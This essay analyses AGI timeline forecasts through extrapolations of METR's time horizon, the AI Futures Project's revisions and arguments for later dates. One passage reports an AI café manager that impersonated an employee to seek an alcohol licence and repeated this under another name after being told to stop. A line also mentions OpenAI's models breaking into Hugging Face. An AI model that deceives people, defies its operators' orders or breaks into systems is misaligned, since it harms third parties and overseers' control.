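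Forecasts also come with conditions that headlines tend to omit. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose that, on this assumption, someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027, but they also see a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Their overall forecast is 45%, and readers could mistake the two figures for different opinions.

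### From a trend to a date

The simplest way to get a date is to extend METR's time horizon until it reaches a task long enough to matter. The calculation is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present horizon)

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models had a time horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) after 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months, and a working year (about 2,000 hours) after 6.2 doublings, or 22 months.

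Some of the other rows use a doubling time of seven months, as observed from 2019 to early 2025. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, because the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long. The 99% rows add about eight doublings, based on the much more speculative assumption that success falls off with task length as it did for GPT-5.

| Doubling time | Success rate | One-month task | One-year task |
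|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 80% | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 3.6 months | 99% | February 2030 | March 2031 |
| 7 months | 50% | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| 7 months | 80% | October 2029 | November 2031 |
| 7 months | 99% | March 2033 | April 2035 |

Forecasts that accept METR's data and share a starting point can still differ on when AI could do a year's work, with dates from 2028 to 2035. An employer might accept an 80% success rate on a task that people can check and redo, but a company that wanted to operate without human staff would need a rate closer to 99%.

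The slower rate is a real possibility. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training computation. Growth hadn't slowed by November, but the argument still applies to the coming year.

The rows also leave out some problems. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for short tasks, equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty, and very little is known about long tasks. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks are also tidy. On the work OpenAI's researchers delegate, the horizon is about two and a quarter hours. If it doubled every five months from there, it would reach a month in May 2029 and a year in late 2030. AA-Briefcase, a test Wiblin describes, consists of month-long projects in fields such as product management,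 with thousands of disorganised files. In July the best model, a version of Claude Fable, completed everything in a project about 3% of the time.

Even a perfect extrapolation of the time horizon would only give the date when AI reaches a particular horizon, not the date of AGI. The AI Futures Project used to derive its date for the automated coder from the time horizon alone, but came to doubt that reaching any particular horizon would mean the automated coder had arrived. In August it added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up is 2, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that the automated coder requires a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from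 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs to each. They acknowledge they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

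Three months later, the project's forecasts changed abruptly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The runs of their model that matched the 1.7 gave a median of February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's data on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

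Nearly all of these results depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so they are less of a consensus than they appear. If AI caused only 44% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, as Tadepalli's argument implies, its effect would be 1.4-fold, not 1.7-fold. The February date has another problem. When something happens that a model gave only a 4% chance, the most likely explanation is that part of the model is wrong, and discarding the runs that failed to predict the event doesn't fix that part. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned of possible errors.

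METR (2026) itself is more cautious about present models. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The project's forecasts have also changed a lot. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. As recently as August, Halstead gave only a 60% chance that the automated coder, a much weaker system than the superhuman researcher, would arrive by January 2030. Changes this large suggest that the next one could be large too, in either direction.

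News reports lag behind these changes. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented Kokotajlo's January forecast, revised from 2027, as news. The forecast was well out of date by then, because *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had already moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The 2027 starting point was also misleading. According to a note that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added to *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year when they published, but their medians were somewhat later.

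### Why it could still take until the mid-2030s

Wiblin thinks automated AI research could come in 2028 but sees a very real chance that the transition lasts until the mid-2030s, partly because nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Great programming skill clearly isn't enough. AI might need the insight of the best few researchers alive, or it might get by with mediocre judgement, great speed and a million copies.

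Some necessary abilities may also be hard to train with present methods. In July, Wiblin cited learning from few examples, coping with very unfamiliar situations, and original insight. AI's mathematical results in the autumn weakened the case that insight is hard to train, but they did little to weaken it for the other two abilities, since no model learned number theory from a handful of examples. Training on tasks with checkable answers may also improve performance only slightly on messier tasks. If so, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain a poor manager for years.

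Another possibility is that full automation of research will matter less than people expect, because a limited supply of chips would still slow every experiment. This would delay the broader kinds of AGI more than it would delay automated research itself.

In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead raises a less familiar obstacle, that companies may be unable to trust AI that is otherwise skilled enough. The AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is a small example. It found suppliers and hired two baristas, but it also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. When its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. A research company couldn't leave an agent like that alone with its most valuable model, however well the agent wrote code.

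The expected slowdown in chips and investment around 2030 makes these reasons more important. Most of the early dates depend on today's rapid growth continuing. If growth slows before AI has automated its own development, each later year will bring less progress than the years before it. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 could therefore reasonably give it only 70% by 2036. Governments or companies could also decide to slow down, a possibility most of these forecasts leave out.

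### Altman's singularity

Sam Altman made his remark about being "in the singularity" on a podcast on July 25, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. He added that he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". If he meant it literally, he was claiming that AGI has already arrived.

In a reply published by Mapping Ignorance, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter judge his claim by Vernor Vinge's definition of the singularity, which requires runaway self-improvement. They object that a released model can't change its own parameters. That objection is now weaker, because METR's assessment suggests that a mild loop of improvement from one model to the next has started at Anthropic.

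The better objection is that growth has not shown a runaway acceleration. In a mathematical singularity, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less, infinitely many doublings would take 3.6 ÷ 0.1, or 36 months. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would always remain finite. METR's doubling time did fall after 2024, from about seven months to about four. But at the start of 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, and Kinniment and colleagues found the same rate in November. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them could miss a modest change but not a runaway acceleration. On Vinge's definition, therefore, Altman's remark was premature in July and still is in December.
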